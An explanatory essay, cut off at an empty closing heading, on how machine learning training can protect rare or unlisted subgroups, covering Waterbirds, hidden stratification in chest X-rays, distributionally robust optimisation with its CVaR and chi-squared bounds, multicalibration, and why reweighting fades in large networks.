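# Protecting rare but important cases that nobody has listed in advance

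## What does it mean to protect a case nobody has listed?

A machine learning model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of from rules that a programmer wrote out. During training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model (its parameters) until its answers on a large collection of examples come close to the right ones. Loss is the measure of how wrong an answer is: near zero for a confident right answer, large for a confident wrong one. Standard practice is to look for the parameters that make the mean loss over the training data as small as possible. Textbooks call this empirical risk minimisation, or ERM; average-loss training is the plainer name. With n training examples, each an input x with its correct label y, it picks the parameters θ that minimise

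(1/n) · Σ loss(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ).

Each of the n examples has the same weight, 1/n, so a kind of case that makes up 1% of the data has roughly 1% of the influence on the result, no matter how important it is to get right.

A model's failure on rare cases is a safety problem when those are the cases in which people get hurt. The problem is often hard to manage because the people overseeing the model cannot name those cases in advance, so they cannot collect more examples of them or test for them. Group-agnostic methods are training methods that try to protect rare cases without labels showing which kind of case each training example is.

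### The Waterbirds example

Much of the research on this problem uses an artificial set of bird pictures. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of photographs and pasted each one onto a background of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The model has to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against land.

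The background is a spurious feature, or shortcut, meaning that it predicts the label in most of the training data but may not do so elsewhere. A model that used only the background would classify about 95% of the 4,795 training images correctly but would misclassify every waterbird in a forest.

A group, or subpopulation, is a set of cases that share a property. For example, images of two kinds of bird on two kinds of background form four groups. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the smallest of these groups, waterbirds on land, has 56 training images (1.2% of the total), while the largest has 3,498 (73.0%). Worst-group accuracy is the model's lowest accuracy on any group the evaluator has defined.

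Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network on average loss, and it reached 97.3% average accuracy on new images but only 60.0% on its worst group. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Chen and colleagues chose their training settings by worst-group performance and did somewhat better, with the same average and 72.6% on waterbirds on land. They also report accuracy for all four groups, which shows where the average comes from.

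| Group | Training images | Share of data | Accuracy | Points added to average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 99.3% | 0.51 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 96.3% | 0.82 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 73.3% | 1.02 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 72.6% | 0.32 |

The last column is each group's error rate multiplied by its share of the training data, which is how Sagawa and colleagues weight their averages. If the four groups counted equally, the same model would score 85.4% instead of 97.3%. Both figures are correct, and which one matters depends on how often a waterbird appears on land and how serious a mistake about it would be.

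Waterbirds is a small and imperfect test. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) still treats it as a standard benchmark, but notes that some of its images are mislabeled. A few wrong labels have a large effect in a group of 56 images.

### Why an average can look fine

If a group makes up 1% of the data and a model fails on half of it, the group adds 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, or half a percentage point, to the average error. If the model errs on 2% of everything else, its overall error is 2.48%, and few people would notice the difference from 2%.

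The same arithmetic applies to the training algorithm. Removing every mistake on the small group lowers average error by half a point, and so does cutting the error on the other 99% by about half a point. In the table above, a 0.7% error rate on landbirds on land lowers average accuracy more than a 27.4% error rate on waterbirds on land.

If the average error is ε and a group's share is p, the group's error rate cannot exceed ε/p. For Waterbirds, this limit is 2.7% divided by 1.2%, or more than 200%, so a model with 97.3% average accuracy could have misclassified every waterbird on land. For the average alone to guarantee that a 1% group has an error rate below 10%, the average error would have to be below 0.1%.

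Averages can mislead about common cases too. In *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, Kale and Bajwa (2026) tested five open models on 6,048 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, divided equally among seven findings. MedGemma-4B had the best overall accuracy, 69.8%, but found only 38% of the collapsed lungs. Its 66.3% accuracy on the collapsed-lung questions looks unremarkable because it was right about roughly 95% of the films without a collapsed lung. Two other models found none of the 432 collapsed lungs, but their overall accuracy was barely above chance, which did give some warning.

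### Unlabelled, very rare and absent cases

The people who build a dataset like Waterbirds know its groups. In other settings, a case can be missing from the overseers' list for different reasons, and what training can do about it depends on the reason.

An unlabelled case is present in the training data, perhaps in large numbers, but nothing marks it as a group. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model that detected collapsed lungs on X-rays. A radiologist reviewing its mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no chest drain, the tube doctors commonly use to treat the condition. In the test data, 80% of the collapsed lungs had a drain, so the drain worked as a shortcut for the model.

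The researchers scored the model by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. The score was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Patients without a drain have not been treated yet, and an untreated collapsed lung can kill. They made up one fifth of the positive cases, so they were not rare, but nobody had thought to label them.

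Very rare cases appear only a few times in a random sample. For *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6,391,012 miles of driving logs from the robotaxi company Waymo for unusual and demanding situations, such as animals or furniture on the road. Automatic filters picked out 0.1% of the miles, and human reviewers kept about a third of those, leaving 0.03%. A random 10,000 miles would include about three such miles, which would probably have little in common.

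An absent case is one that does not occur in the training data. The COVID-19 pandemic was an absent case for software that hospitals had adopted before it began. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) studied a widely used model that warns of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). They compared its alerts in the three weeks before and the three weeks after each health system's first COVID-19 case. Daily alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many. The increase does not establish that the model had become less accurate, because the researchers did not measure accuracy and the remaining patients were sicker on average. But hospitals had to decide what to do with the alerts before anyone could know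 whether the model had become less accurate.

A method that helps with one kind of case may do nothing for another. Many of the methods give some training examples more weight. If a fifth of the collapsed lungs in the training data lack a drain, the model has plenty of examples to learn from when they are given extra weight. With only five examples, the model may mostly learn those five. With none, there is nothing to weight. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) state formally in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* that no algorithm can control the loss of a group that has almost no chance of appearing in the sample. The kinds of case are not sharply separated, though. For example, when the group labels are withheld, the smallest Waterbirds group is both unlabelled and fairly rare.

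### Why overseers cannot simply write the list

The obvious remedy, listing every group that matters and labelling the data accordingly, can be hard to carry out. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues judge that labelling every possible subclass of medical images is time-consuming at best and may be impossible. Finding examples to label is also harder when the cases are rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages to ChatGPT show signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. At that rate, a reviewer would have to read about 200,000 randomly chosen messages to find 100 examples. An automatic filter shortens the search, but for something this uncommon even an accurate filter can raise more false alarms than true ones.

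Each added yes-or-no attribute also doubles the number of groups. Sagawa and colleagues grouped celebrity photographs by five such attributes and a yes-or-no label, which made 2⁶ = 64 groups. Seventeen attributes and the label would make 262,144 groups, more than the 162,770 training photographs, so most groups would be empty or nearly empty.

An inexact list can still help. With those 64 groups, which used lipstick-wearing as a stand-in for gender, accuracy on the worst of the four groups of interest was 78.9%, compared with 37.8% for average-loss training and 86.7% with the exact groups. But somebody still had to guess roughly the right attribute, and for some failures no record would prompt that guess. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points to errors that come from properties of the image signal that no clinical log contains.

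Other situations are new, or new in some way that matters. In December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 of them. But the cars sometimes requested a confirmation check first, and so many requests arrived at once that a backlog built up and the delayed cars added to the congestion. Anyone listing rare cases would include a dark signal, but the trouble came from thousands of them on the same day, and better training on single intersections might not have prevented it.

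A list can also be too coarse. In 2025, Xu and colleagues sorted their driving logs into eleven categories, including "Construction" and "Others". In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Five months later it recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles over closed freeway lanes and police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo was therefore still adding to its list of dangerous cases after the cars were on the road, though we can't tell from the recalls whether such scenes were missing from the training data.

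### The methods, and what "protection" can mean

Three families of methods are meant to work without the list. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) trains the model to do well under the worst reweighting of the data within a set limit. Error upweighting trains a model once, finds the training examples it gets wrong, and gives them more weight in a second round of training. Methods that infer hidden groups or environments search the data for parts in which the shortcut behaves differently, such as the records of different hospitals, and then train as if those parts were labelled groups.

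Researchers in all three families write of robustness or protection, and they can mean quite different things by it.

Protecting an unlisted case sometimes means proving an upper limit on the loss. Hashimoto and colleagues proved that, if every group makes up at least a known share of the data, a quantity that can be computed without group labels is an upper limit on each group's loss. The result is appealing for safety because it covers groups that nobody has named. But it holds only under its assumptions, and an upper limit can be correct and still too high to be useful.

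More often the evidence is a measured gain on known groups. With error upweighting, Liu and colleagues raised accuracy on waterbirds on land from 72.6% to 86.0%, while average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.6%. They gave the algorithm no group labels for the training images, but used labelled groups in separate validation data to choose its settings. They also needed labels to measure the gain, so a figure like this always describes a group somebody has listed, even when the method is meant for unlisted groups.

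Without a list, we can only hope that the unlisted cases are similar to ones already tested. A hospital that adopts such a method because it worked on birds and celebrity photographs assumes that its own hidden groups resemble the ones in the benchmarks. That is sometimes reasonable, but it depends on how they resemble each other. In tests of 20 algorithms on 12 datasets, Yang and colleagues found consistent gains when the problem was a shortcut or an uneven mix of classes, but none when the test data had attributes that were absent from training. In early 2020, nobody could have had more than this kind of hope for the sepsis model, because there were no COVID-19 patients to test it on.

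## What does distributionally robust optimisation guarantee?

The upper limit that Hashimoto and colleagues proved belongs to distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). We can think of its worst reweighting as the choice of an imaginary adversary, who wants the model's loss to be as high as possible. The training algorithm looks for the parameters that do best against this adversary:

minimise over θ the maximum over allowed weights w of (1/n) · Σ wᵢ · loss(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ).

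The weights cannot be negative and must average 1, so the adversary can make some cases count more only by making others count less. If the adversary cannot vary the weights, they all equal 1 and the formula reduces to average-loss training. DRO's guarantee depends on how much the adversary can vary them.

### A bound for groups without names

Suppose a group makes up 1% of the data. To find its mean loss, we would normally pick out its members and average their losses. We get the same number if we give each member a weight of 100 and every other case a weight of 0, and average the weighted losses over the whole dataset. For a group with share α, each member's weight is 1/α.

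Now let the adversary choose any weights between 0 and 1/α. The weights that single out our group are among the options, so the adversary can always reach that group's mean loss or something higher. The same goes for every other group with a share of at least α, because a larger group needs smaller weights. The adversary does best by giving the full 1/α to the cases with the highest losses, and the weight runs out after a fraction α of the data. The result is the mean loss over the worst fraction α of cases, which is known in finance as conditional value at risk, or CVaR. So

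mean loss of any group with share α or more ≤ CVaR at level α.

For example, suppose a model's losses on ten cases are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 1.5 and 2.5. The mean is 0.6. With α = 0.2, CVaR is the mean of the two highest losses, 2.0. Any group of two or more cases has a mean loss of at most 2.0, whichever cases belong to it. The bound does not cover a group of one, and one case here has a loss of 2.5.

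The bound covers any group that makes up at least α of the data, even if nobody has noticed what its members have in common. For example, if patients with an untreated collapsed lung make up at least α of the data, the bound covers them even if no radiologist ever thinks about chest drains. Because it limits the mean loss within the group, the bound still holds if the group's share of cases later changes, as long as the group contains the same kind of cases.

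The bound is also as tight as it can be without further assumptions. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020) proved in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* that every group with a share of at least α is a reweighting capped at 1/α, and that every such reweighting is a group if cases can belong to a group in part. CVaR is therefore the exact worst case over all groups of at least that size.

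To train on CVaR, the algorithm does not have to search through groups. An equivalent formula is

CVaR at level α = the minimum over η of η + (1/α) · mean of max(loss − η, 0).

Here η is a cutoff, and an example whose loss falls below it contributes nothing. In the earlier illustration with ten losses, two losses exceed a cutoff of 1, by 0.5 and 1.5. The sum of these excesses divided by ten is 0.2. Multiplying by 1/α = 5 gives 1, and adding the cutoff gives 2.0 again. The algorithm adjusts η and the model's parameters together.

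### The chi-squared version

Hashimoto and colleagues limited the adversary by capping the chi-squared divergence, which is the mean of (w − 1)² over the data, rather than each weight. The divergence is zero when all the weights are 1 and grows as they become less even. They showed that if the cap (or "radius") is at least (1/α − 1)², the highest average loss the adversary can reach is an upper limit on the mean loss of a group with share α.

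The proof uses the fact that the weights w that single out the group never exceed 1/α. If the group makes up at most half of the data, (w − 1)² therefore never exceeds (1/α − 1)², so its mean doesn't either.

That last step keeps the bound safe but makes it much looser than necessary. For α = 0.01, the radius is 99², or 9,801. If the group does not overlap with any other, 1% of the cases have a weight of 100 and the other 99% have a weight of 0, for which (w − 1)² is 1. The group's actual divergence is then 0.01 × 9,801 + 0.99 × 1 = 99. A 1% group that does overlap with others has a smaller divergence, so a radius of 99 would have been enough. With 9,801, the adversary can also single out groups that make up about 0.01% of the data, a hundred times rarer than the ones the overseers meant to protect.

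*DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) shows that the worst group's loss is at most CVaR, which is at most the chi-squared bound. (Its radius is half as large only because it defines the divergence with a factor of ½.) CVaR is therefore the tighter bound, but Hashimoto and colleagues chose the chi-squared version because it was straightforward to optimise and worked better than the other divergences they tested. Both versions use a cutoff, but CVaR counts all examples above it equally, while in the chi-squared version an example's influence grows with its loss.

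The bound is nearly exact when everyone in the worst-served group has about the same loss and everyone else has a lower one. According to Hashimoto and colleagues, the worst situation is when α is small and a group with a low average loss contains a few members with very high losses. The algorithm then works on reducing the losses of those few members, although their group as a whole is already doing well.

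### When a badly served group shrinks

Hashimoto and colleagues studied services that retrain on data from their own users. If a speech recogniser works badly for people with a certain accent, some of them stop using it. The next version then has fewer recordings of that accent to learn from and may do even worse. In their model, a group's users in the next round are those who stay plus any newcomers, and fewer stay when the group's loss is higher.

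Even a fair starting point can be unstable when a model is trained to minimise average loss. Suppose half of the users want the answer −1, half want 1, and each user's loss is the distance between the model's answer and the one they want. Every answer from −1 to 1 has the same average loss, including 0, which treats both halves alike. But as soon as one group is slightly larger, the answer with the lowest average loss is the one that group wants. With a 10% minority, average-loss training gave an answer of about −1, the majority's answer, while DRO stayed close to 0.

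In a simulated classification task with two groups that started out equal, average-loss training became unstable, and on most runs the group that had fallen behind lost accuracy rapidly after about 300 rounds. With DRO, accuracy stayed at about 80%. The researchers proved that a group's share never falls below α if the robust loss stays under a certain threshold in every round. The threshold depends on how readily users leave when they are served badly and on how many new users arrive. The researchers acknowledge that this condition is hard to verify in practice.

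They then tested the idea with people, using software that suggests the next word as someone types. They trained simple language models on 366,361 tweets in two dialects, African-American English and Standard American English, mixed in five proportions. For each mixture, they trained one model on average loss and another with DRO. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk crowdsourcing site retyped ten tweets in one of the dialects using one of the ten models. They then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would use such a system for their own writing. The researchers collected 1,000 responses and used them to simulate how the two groups of users would grow or shrink.

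For the minority dialect, DRO raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and the share of users who would stay from 0.7 to 0.85, while the figures for the majority dialect fell only slightly. This is encouraging, but nobody left or joined a service, and the workers were typing tweets that the researchers had assigned. The minority group was also more satisfied than the majority. The workers' comments suggest that they especially liked having the software complete slang, so some of the gain may come from a difference between the training loss and what people enjoy.

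### The price of a worst-case bound

With right-or-wrong loss, the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. The adversary puts as much weight as possible on the mistakes, so if the average error is ε, CVaR at level α is ε/α, or 1 if ε is larger than α. Simple arithmetic gave the same limit for Waterbirds without any robust method. For error rates, the CVaR bound contains no information beyond the average error and the size of the group.

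To guarantee that no 1% group has an error rate above 50%, the average error must be at most 0.5%. For a one-in-a-million group and a limit of 10%, the model can make at most one error in ten million cases. The chi-squared bound is far more demanding. With radius ρ, the adversary can raise the error rate from ε to ε + √(ρ · ε · (1 − ε)), again capped at 1. The table compares the average error that each bound requires, using the radius from Hashimoto and colleagues' proof.

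| Smallest group to protect | Highest error allowed in it | Average error needed with CVaR | Average error needed with chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of cases | 50% | 1 in 20 | about 1 in 330 |
| 1% of cases | 50% | 1 in 200 | about 1 in 39,000 |
| 1% of cases | 10% | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 980,000 |
| 1 in a million | 10% | 1 in 10 million | about 1 in 100 trillion |

For small groups, the chi-squared requirement is roughly the square of the CVaR requirement. A model can miss these targets and still perform well on every real group. Even on waterbirds on land, the model did far better than the bound implied by its average performance. But when a model misses the targets, the theorem does not guarantee good performance on a group, so we have to measure that group to find out.

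Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) showed in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that the problem extends beyond CVaR. They studied a broad family of limits on the adversary, including the chi-squared limit, and proved that the classifier with the lower average error also has the lower robust error, as long as the robust error is below 1. A developer who chooses training settings by comparing classifiers' robust error will therefore pick the classifier with the lowest average error.

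Right-or-wrong loss sorts cases into only two kinds, so the adversary's best result depends only on the number of mistakes. Suppose two classifiers each make 20 mistakes on 1,000 cases. The first makes all of its mistakes on the 50 patients from one small clinic, so it fails 40% of them. The second's mistakes are scattered, and only one falls on a patient from the clinic. At a level of 5%, CVaR is 40% for both. For the second classifier, the adversary can choose the 20 mistakes plus any 30 other cases, even though nobody would recognise those 50 cases as a group.

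In practice, developers train classifiers on smooth losses, because right-or-wrong loss gives an algorithm no gradual slope to follow. One example is logistic loss, which is higher the more confident the wrong answer is. Hu and colleagues also proved that, for smooth losses, DRO makes the same decisions as average-loss training when data is unlimited and the model is flexible enough to represent any classifier. With limited data and a limited model, they proved that in two-class tasks any solution that DRO reaches is also a solution of average-loss training with a steeper loss, one that penalises large mistakes more heavily.

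The second result does not rule out DRO helping. A simple model often cannot perform well on all groups at once, and a steeper loss can shift the compromise towards the cases where the model does worst, as in Hashimoto and colleagues' simulations. But a steeper loss does not reliably reduce mistakes in the worst group, because it may equally shift the model towards outliers, such as mislabelled cases.

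Hu and colleagues' experiments suggest that this happens. They trained linear classifiers on eight datasets and measured the error rate after an adversary had reweighted whole groups, which were either the classes or subcategories within them. DRO without groups, which could weight each case separately, had a higher average error than ordinary training in all 12 comparisons, and a higher error under the reweighting of groups in nine. A version of DRO that was given the groups, and had to weight every case in a group equally, did much better. On a letter-recognition dataset grouped by class, the error under reweighting was 36.6% for ordinary training, 34.7% for DRO without groups and 22.5% for DRO with them.

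Hashimoto and colleagues rightly accept that the bound can be loose for classification, but point out that it is still a valid upper limit. They also call their method unsuitable for high-stakes fairness decisions, such as loans and admissions, because the groups the adversary picks may differ from those that have historically suffered discrimination. Similarly, in safety, if the adversary puts its weight on an arbitrary collection of hard cases, training may improve those cases without improving the dangerous group.

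### What the theorem takes for granted

Someone has to choose α before training. *Distributionally Robust Survival Analysis* (Hu and Chen, 2022), which applies the method to predicting how long patients survive, explicitly offers no guarantee for groups rarer than α. With α = 0.1, the rarest group it aims to protect makes up 10% of the population. If losses are never negative, the protection weakens gradually below that threshold. A group half as large as α can have an average loss of at most twice the CVaR bound, and a group a tenth as large at most ten times the bound. For error rates, ten times the bound will usually be more than 100%, so it places no limit on the group's error rate.

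Choosing α is difficult because the overseers do not know how common an unforeseen group is. If they set α too high, the guarantee does not cover the group. If they set it very low to be safe, the required average error becomes unreachable, and training concentrates on a few extreme cases. A group that once met the threshold can also fall below it as users leave. The theorem works without a list of groups, but the overseers still need the size of the smallest one that matters, and that can be just as hard to know for unforeseen situations.

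The theorem also applies to the whole population, while a developer has only a sample. With 10,000 examples and α = 1%, the worst fraction is 100 examples, which may be enough for a rough estimate. With α at one in a million, it is a hundredth of one example. Even in an especially favourable setting, where many people label each input, Duchi and colleagues found that the possible error in the estimated bound is proportional to 1/α and shrinks only with the square root of the amount of data. Lowering α by a factor of ten while keeping the same precision would therefore require a hundred times as much data.

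The theorem does not ensure that training will make the limit low enough to be useful. If two groups need conflicting answers to the same question, even the lowest achievable CVaR may still be high. The CVaR also has to be low on fresh data. A large network can fit every training example almost perfectly. Its worst-case training loss is then close to zero too, as Sagawa and colleagues observe in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks*, even if it fails on new members of a group.

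The adversary can only reweight cases in the training data. Awasthi, Jung and Morgenstern (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Data Join*, point out that the allowed distributions exclude entirely new cases and even slightly altered versions of the training cases.

### Groups that depend only on the inputs

The adversary can form arbitrary groups because it can pick cases one by one. One way to restrict it is to require groups to depend only on the inputs, for example on the X-ray and not on the diagnosis it was labelled with. Two cases with the same inputs then always get the same weight, so the adversary can no longer pick out the cases with wrong labels.

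The bound can depend heavily on whether the adversary may use the labels to choose groups, or only the inputs. Suppose a classifier is always right, but 10% of the labels are wrong at random, so it appears to make mistakes on 10% of cases. If the adversary can choose any group with a share of at least 10%, it chooses the mislabelled cases, and the bound on the error rate is 100%. If groups may depend only on the inputs, no group does worse than any other, and the bound is 10%.

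Duchi and colleagues developed a training method based on this idea. The bound is still a CVaR, but of the expected loss for each input instead of the loss observed on each case. Most inputs occur only once, which makes their expected loss hard to estimate. A hospital has one X-ray of a given patient on a given day, and one label does not show the expected loss. The researchers therefore assumed that similar inputs have similar expected losses, with the expected loss changing smoothly between them. The method smooths the losses of nearby examples before looking for the worst group. A constant controls the amount of smoothing. At one extreme the method becomes average-loss training, and at the other it becomes ordinary DRO.

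They proved a result for finite samples. Let n be the number of examples and d the number of input features. Then, with high probability, the trained model's loss on the worst group that makes up at least α of the inputs is no more than

the best achievable value of the robust objective + an error term that shrinks like n^(−(p−1)/(d+1)).

The setting p lies between 1 and 2. A lower value brings the objective closer to the true worst-group loss, but makes the error term shrink more slowly. Even with p = 2, the error term shrinks slowly when there are many features. Halving it takes 2¹¹, or 2,048, times as many examples with ten features, and about two quadrillion times as many with 50. For photographs, which have thousands of pixel values, the rate is too slow to be useful in practice.

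This result is cautious, however. The researchers also proved that the value they compute from the data is an upper limit, up to an error that shrinks like n^(−1/4) regardless of the number of features, so 16 times as much data halves the error. In a simulation with 50 features, their method did better than both average-loss training and ordinary DRO once it had more than 1,000 examples.

On real data, the results depended on the type of task. For COMPAS, a dataset about whether people convicted of crimes will reoffend, the researchers split the test cases in seven ways, such as by sex or by age, and measured the error rate in the worse half of each split. Average-loss training gave error rates between 37.5% and 44.6%. Training on CVaR raised them by 1.2 to 7.4 percentage points. The better of two versions of the researchers' method lowered them by 1.1 to 2.6 points on six of the splits and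 raised the error rate by 0.4 points on the seventh, though some of these differences are within the margin of error.

Ordinary DRO did better when the task was to predict a number. In this task, a model had to predict human ratings of how similar two words are in meaning. On the hardest 5% of word pairs, average-loss training was little better than guessing. Ordinary DRO cut the error nearly in half, and considering only groups defined by the inputs reduced it further. This fits Hu and colleagues' analysis, because in such tasks the training loss can be the same as the loss that matters afterwards.

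The restriction requires the developer to choose which inputs count, how to measure the similarity of two inputs, and how smooth to assume the loss is. It also assumes that the relationship between inputs and labels is the same in every group, which may not be true if something unrecorded matters, such as a person's income in the COMPAS data. Duchi and colleagues offer an extension for this case, but the developer has to supply a limit on how much the unrecorded factors can change the expected loss. As that limit rises, the method turns back into ordinary DRO.

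### Very large families of groups

A developer can go further and specify which groups count. Hu and colleagues suggest grouping the data by class, by subcategory, or by the time and place of collection, because cases collected together are likely to become more or less common together. This rules out arbitrary groups, but the developer needs a list again. Listing the hospitals where the data was collected is still easier than listing everything that could go wrong.

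Some families of groups are much larger than a short list but still don't include every possible group, and nobody writes them out one by one. For example, 20 yes-or-no facts about a patient define 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, overlapping groups, because each group can require a fact to be true, require it to be false or ignore it. Whoever chooses the 20 facts doesn't have to guess which combination will cause trouble.

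*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced a guarantee for families like this, called multicalibration. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often things happen, so that about 30% of the patients it gives a 30% chance of a disease have the disease. A model can be calibrated overall but wrong about two groups if its errors cancel out, for example if the true rate is 10% in one group and 50% in the other. Multicalibration requires the probabilities to match, within a small tolerance, in every group of the family.

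A simple procedure shows why this is possible:

1. Start with any model that predicts probabilities.
2. Search for a group in the family, and a predicted probability, for which the actual rate differs from the prediction by more than the tolerance.
3. Move the predictions for those cases to the actual rate.
4. Repeat until the search finds nothing.

Each correction lowers the model's mean squared error by the square of the gap multiplied by the share of cases affected. Since that error starts at no more than 1 and cannot fall below 0, the process must end. If every correction closes a gap of at least five percentage points and affects at least 1% of the cases, there can be at most 1/(0.05² × 0.01) = 40,000 corrections. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that, for any family of large groups, there is a multicalibrated model only slightly more complex than a description of the groups.

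Unlike DRO, these corrections do not trade one group's interests against another's, because each one also improves the model's average squared error. But the guarantee is about probabilities, and a calibrated model can still be inaccurate. If half of the patients in a group have the disease and the model gives every patient in the group a 50% chance, it is perfectly calibrated for that group but does not help a doctor tell which patients are ill. It would at least show the doctor that those cases are uncertain, which a confident wrong answer would not.

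Subgroup fairness, a related approach, compares how a model treats the many groups that can be formed from protected attributes such as race, sex and age. It is meant to catch a model that looks fair on each attribute separately but fails people with a particular combination of them.

The developer still has to specify the family of groups in advance, and the groups have to be large. Hashimoto and colleagues use neither approach because it is hard to define features that would pick out the groups that matter in a service that knows little about its users. How much this limits the guarantee depends on the family chosen. A family of every group that a simple program could pick out from the pixels of an X-ray may well include patients without a chest drain, though nobody has labelled them. A family built from age, sex and hospital would include them only if one of those facts happened to show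 who had a drain.

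## Does the guarantee survive in large neural networks?

The CVaR bound applies to neural networks of any size, but training directly lowers the CVaR only on the training examples. A model's generalisation gap is its loss on new cases minus its loss on the training examples. Each group has its own gap, and in a large network the gap can be small on average but very large for a rare group.

Sagawa and colleagues trained a network on Waterbirds to minimize average loss. It classified every training image correctly but had only 60.0% accuracy on new images from the worst group, a problem that the training losses did not reveal.

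If a network has zero loss on every training example, its average loss is zero however the examples are weighted, so DRO has nothing left to correct. Sagawa and colleagues tested Group DRO, which minimises the worst loss over labelled groups. With ordinary settings, it did little or no better than standard training on two of their three datasets. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, worst-group accuracy was 41.1% with both methods. On MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which words like "never" are a shortcut for spotting contradictions, Group DRO raised it only from 65.7% to 66.4%.

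On Waterbirds, however, Group DRO reached 76.9%, even though it too had fitted every training image. Many networks can fit the same data perfectly, so the weights might still influence which one the training algorithm finds.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested how long that influence lasts. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs with 17 different weightings, from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images a network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the effect had disappeared for most of the weightings. On average, 82% of the 17 weightings agreed on a test image's label, compared with 78% of runs that differed only in their random starting point. (The 82% compares majority votes over nine runs, which tend to agree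 more than single runs do.)

### The generalised reweighting theorem

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, proved that under certain conditions the weights have no effect at all on the final model. Their theorem concerns any method that gives each example i a weight qᵢ at every training step and adjusts the parameters to reduce the weighted loss

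Σ qᵢ · loss(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ), where the weights add up to 1.

Generalised reweighting allows the weights on training examples to stay fixed or change at every step in response to the losses. It therefore includes average-loss training, CVaR, chi-squared DRO and Group DRO, as well as the second round of error upweighting, in which the weights are fixed.

The proof is easiest to follow for a linear model, which multiplies each input feature by a parameter and adds up the results. Suppose the model has more parameters than there are training examples, and the loss is half the squared error. Each training step is then

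new θ = old θ − η · Σ qᵢ · (prediction for xᵢ − yᵢ) · xᵢ,

where η is the step size. The weight and the error are just numbers that multiply the input xᵢ. However the weights change, the total movement away from the starting point is therefore always a combination of the training inputs, or in mathematical terms it stays in their span. If no input is a combination of the others, the span contains only one point that fits every example exactly. Any method whose training error goes to zero must end up there.

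For example, take two training inputs, (1, 0, 1) with label 3 and (0, 1, 1) with label 0, and start with all three parameters at zero. Training can only reach parameters of the form a · (1, 0, 1) + b · (0, 1, 1). Fitting both labels requires 2a + b = 3 and a + 2b = 0, so a = 2, b = −1 and the parameters are (2, −1, 1). The parameters (3, 0, 0) would also fit both examples, but training cannot reach them with any choice of weights. The weights affect the path and speed of training but not the final parameters, because they do not appear in the two equations that determine a and b.

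Zhai and colleagues demonstrated this with six images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, five zeros and a single one. They trained a linear model with 784 parameters in three ways: on average loss, with fixed weights that balanced the two digits, and with Group DRO. Each time, the training loss went to zero and the parameters converged to the same point. The example illustrates the algebra well, but it is too small to show how much the result matters in practice.

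The theorem extends to fully connected neural networks with very wide layers. In such a network, each parameter moves so little during training that the network behaves almost like a linear model with fixed features. On any new input of limited size, the difference between the outputs of a network trained with reweighting and one trained on the average loss provably shrinks at least as fast as (width)^(−1/4) as width grows. In the limit of infinite width, the two networks make the same predictions for every group, so the reweighted one has the same failures.

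Classification needs a separate argument because logistic loss never reaches zero. Once a linear model classifies every example correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by making its parameters larger. An example's margin measures how far it lies on the correct side of the model's decision boundary. For large margins, logistic loss is approximately e^(−margin), so giving an example a weight of 256 has the same effect as reducing its margin by ln 256, or about 5.5. As the parameters grow, the margins grow without limit, and 5.5 becomes negligible relative to them.

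The boundary settles as far as possible from the nearest training examples, so its position depends on where the examples are, not on their weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) explained why the effect of fixed weights fades, and Zhai and colleagues extended the linear result to weights that change during training. They could not extend it to wide networks trained without regularisation, because the linear approximation breaks down when the parameters grow without limit.

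### Where the conditions fail

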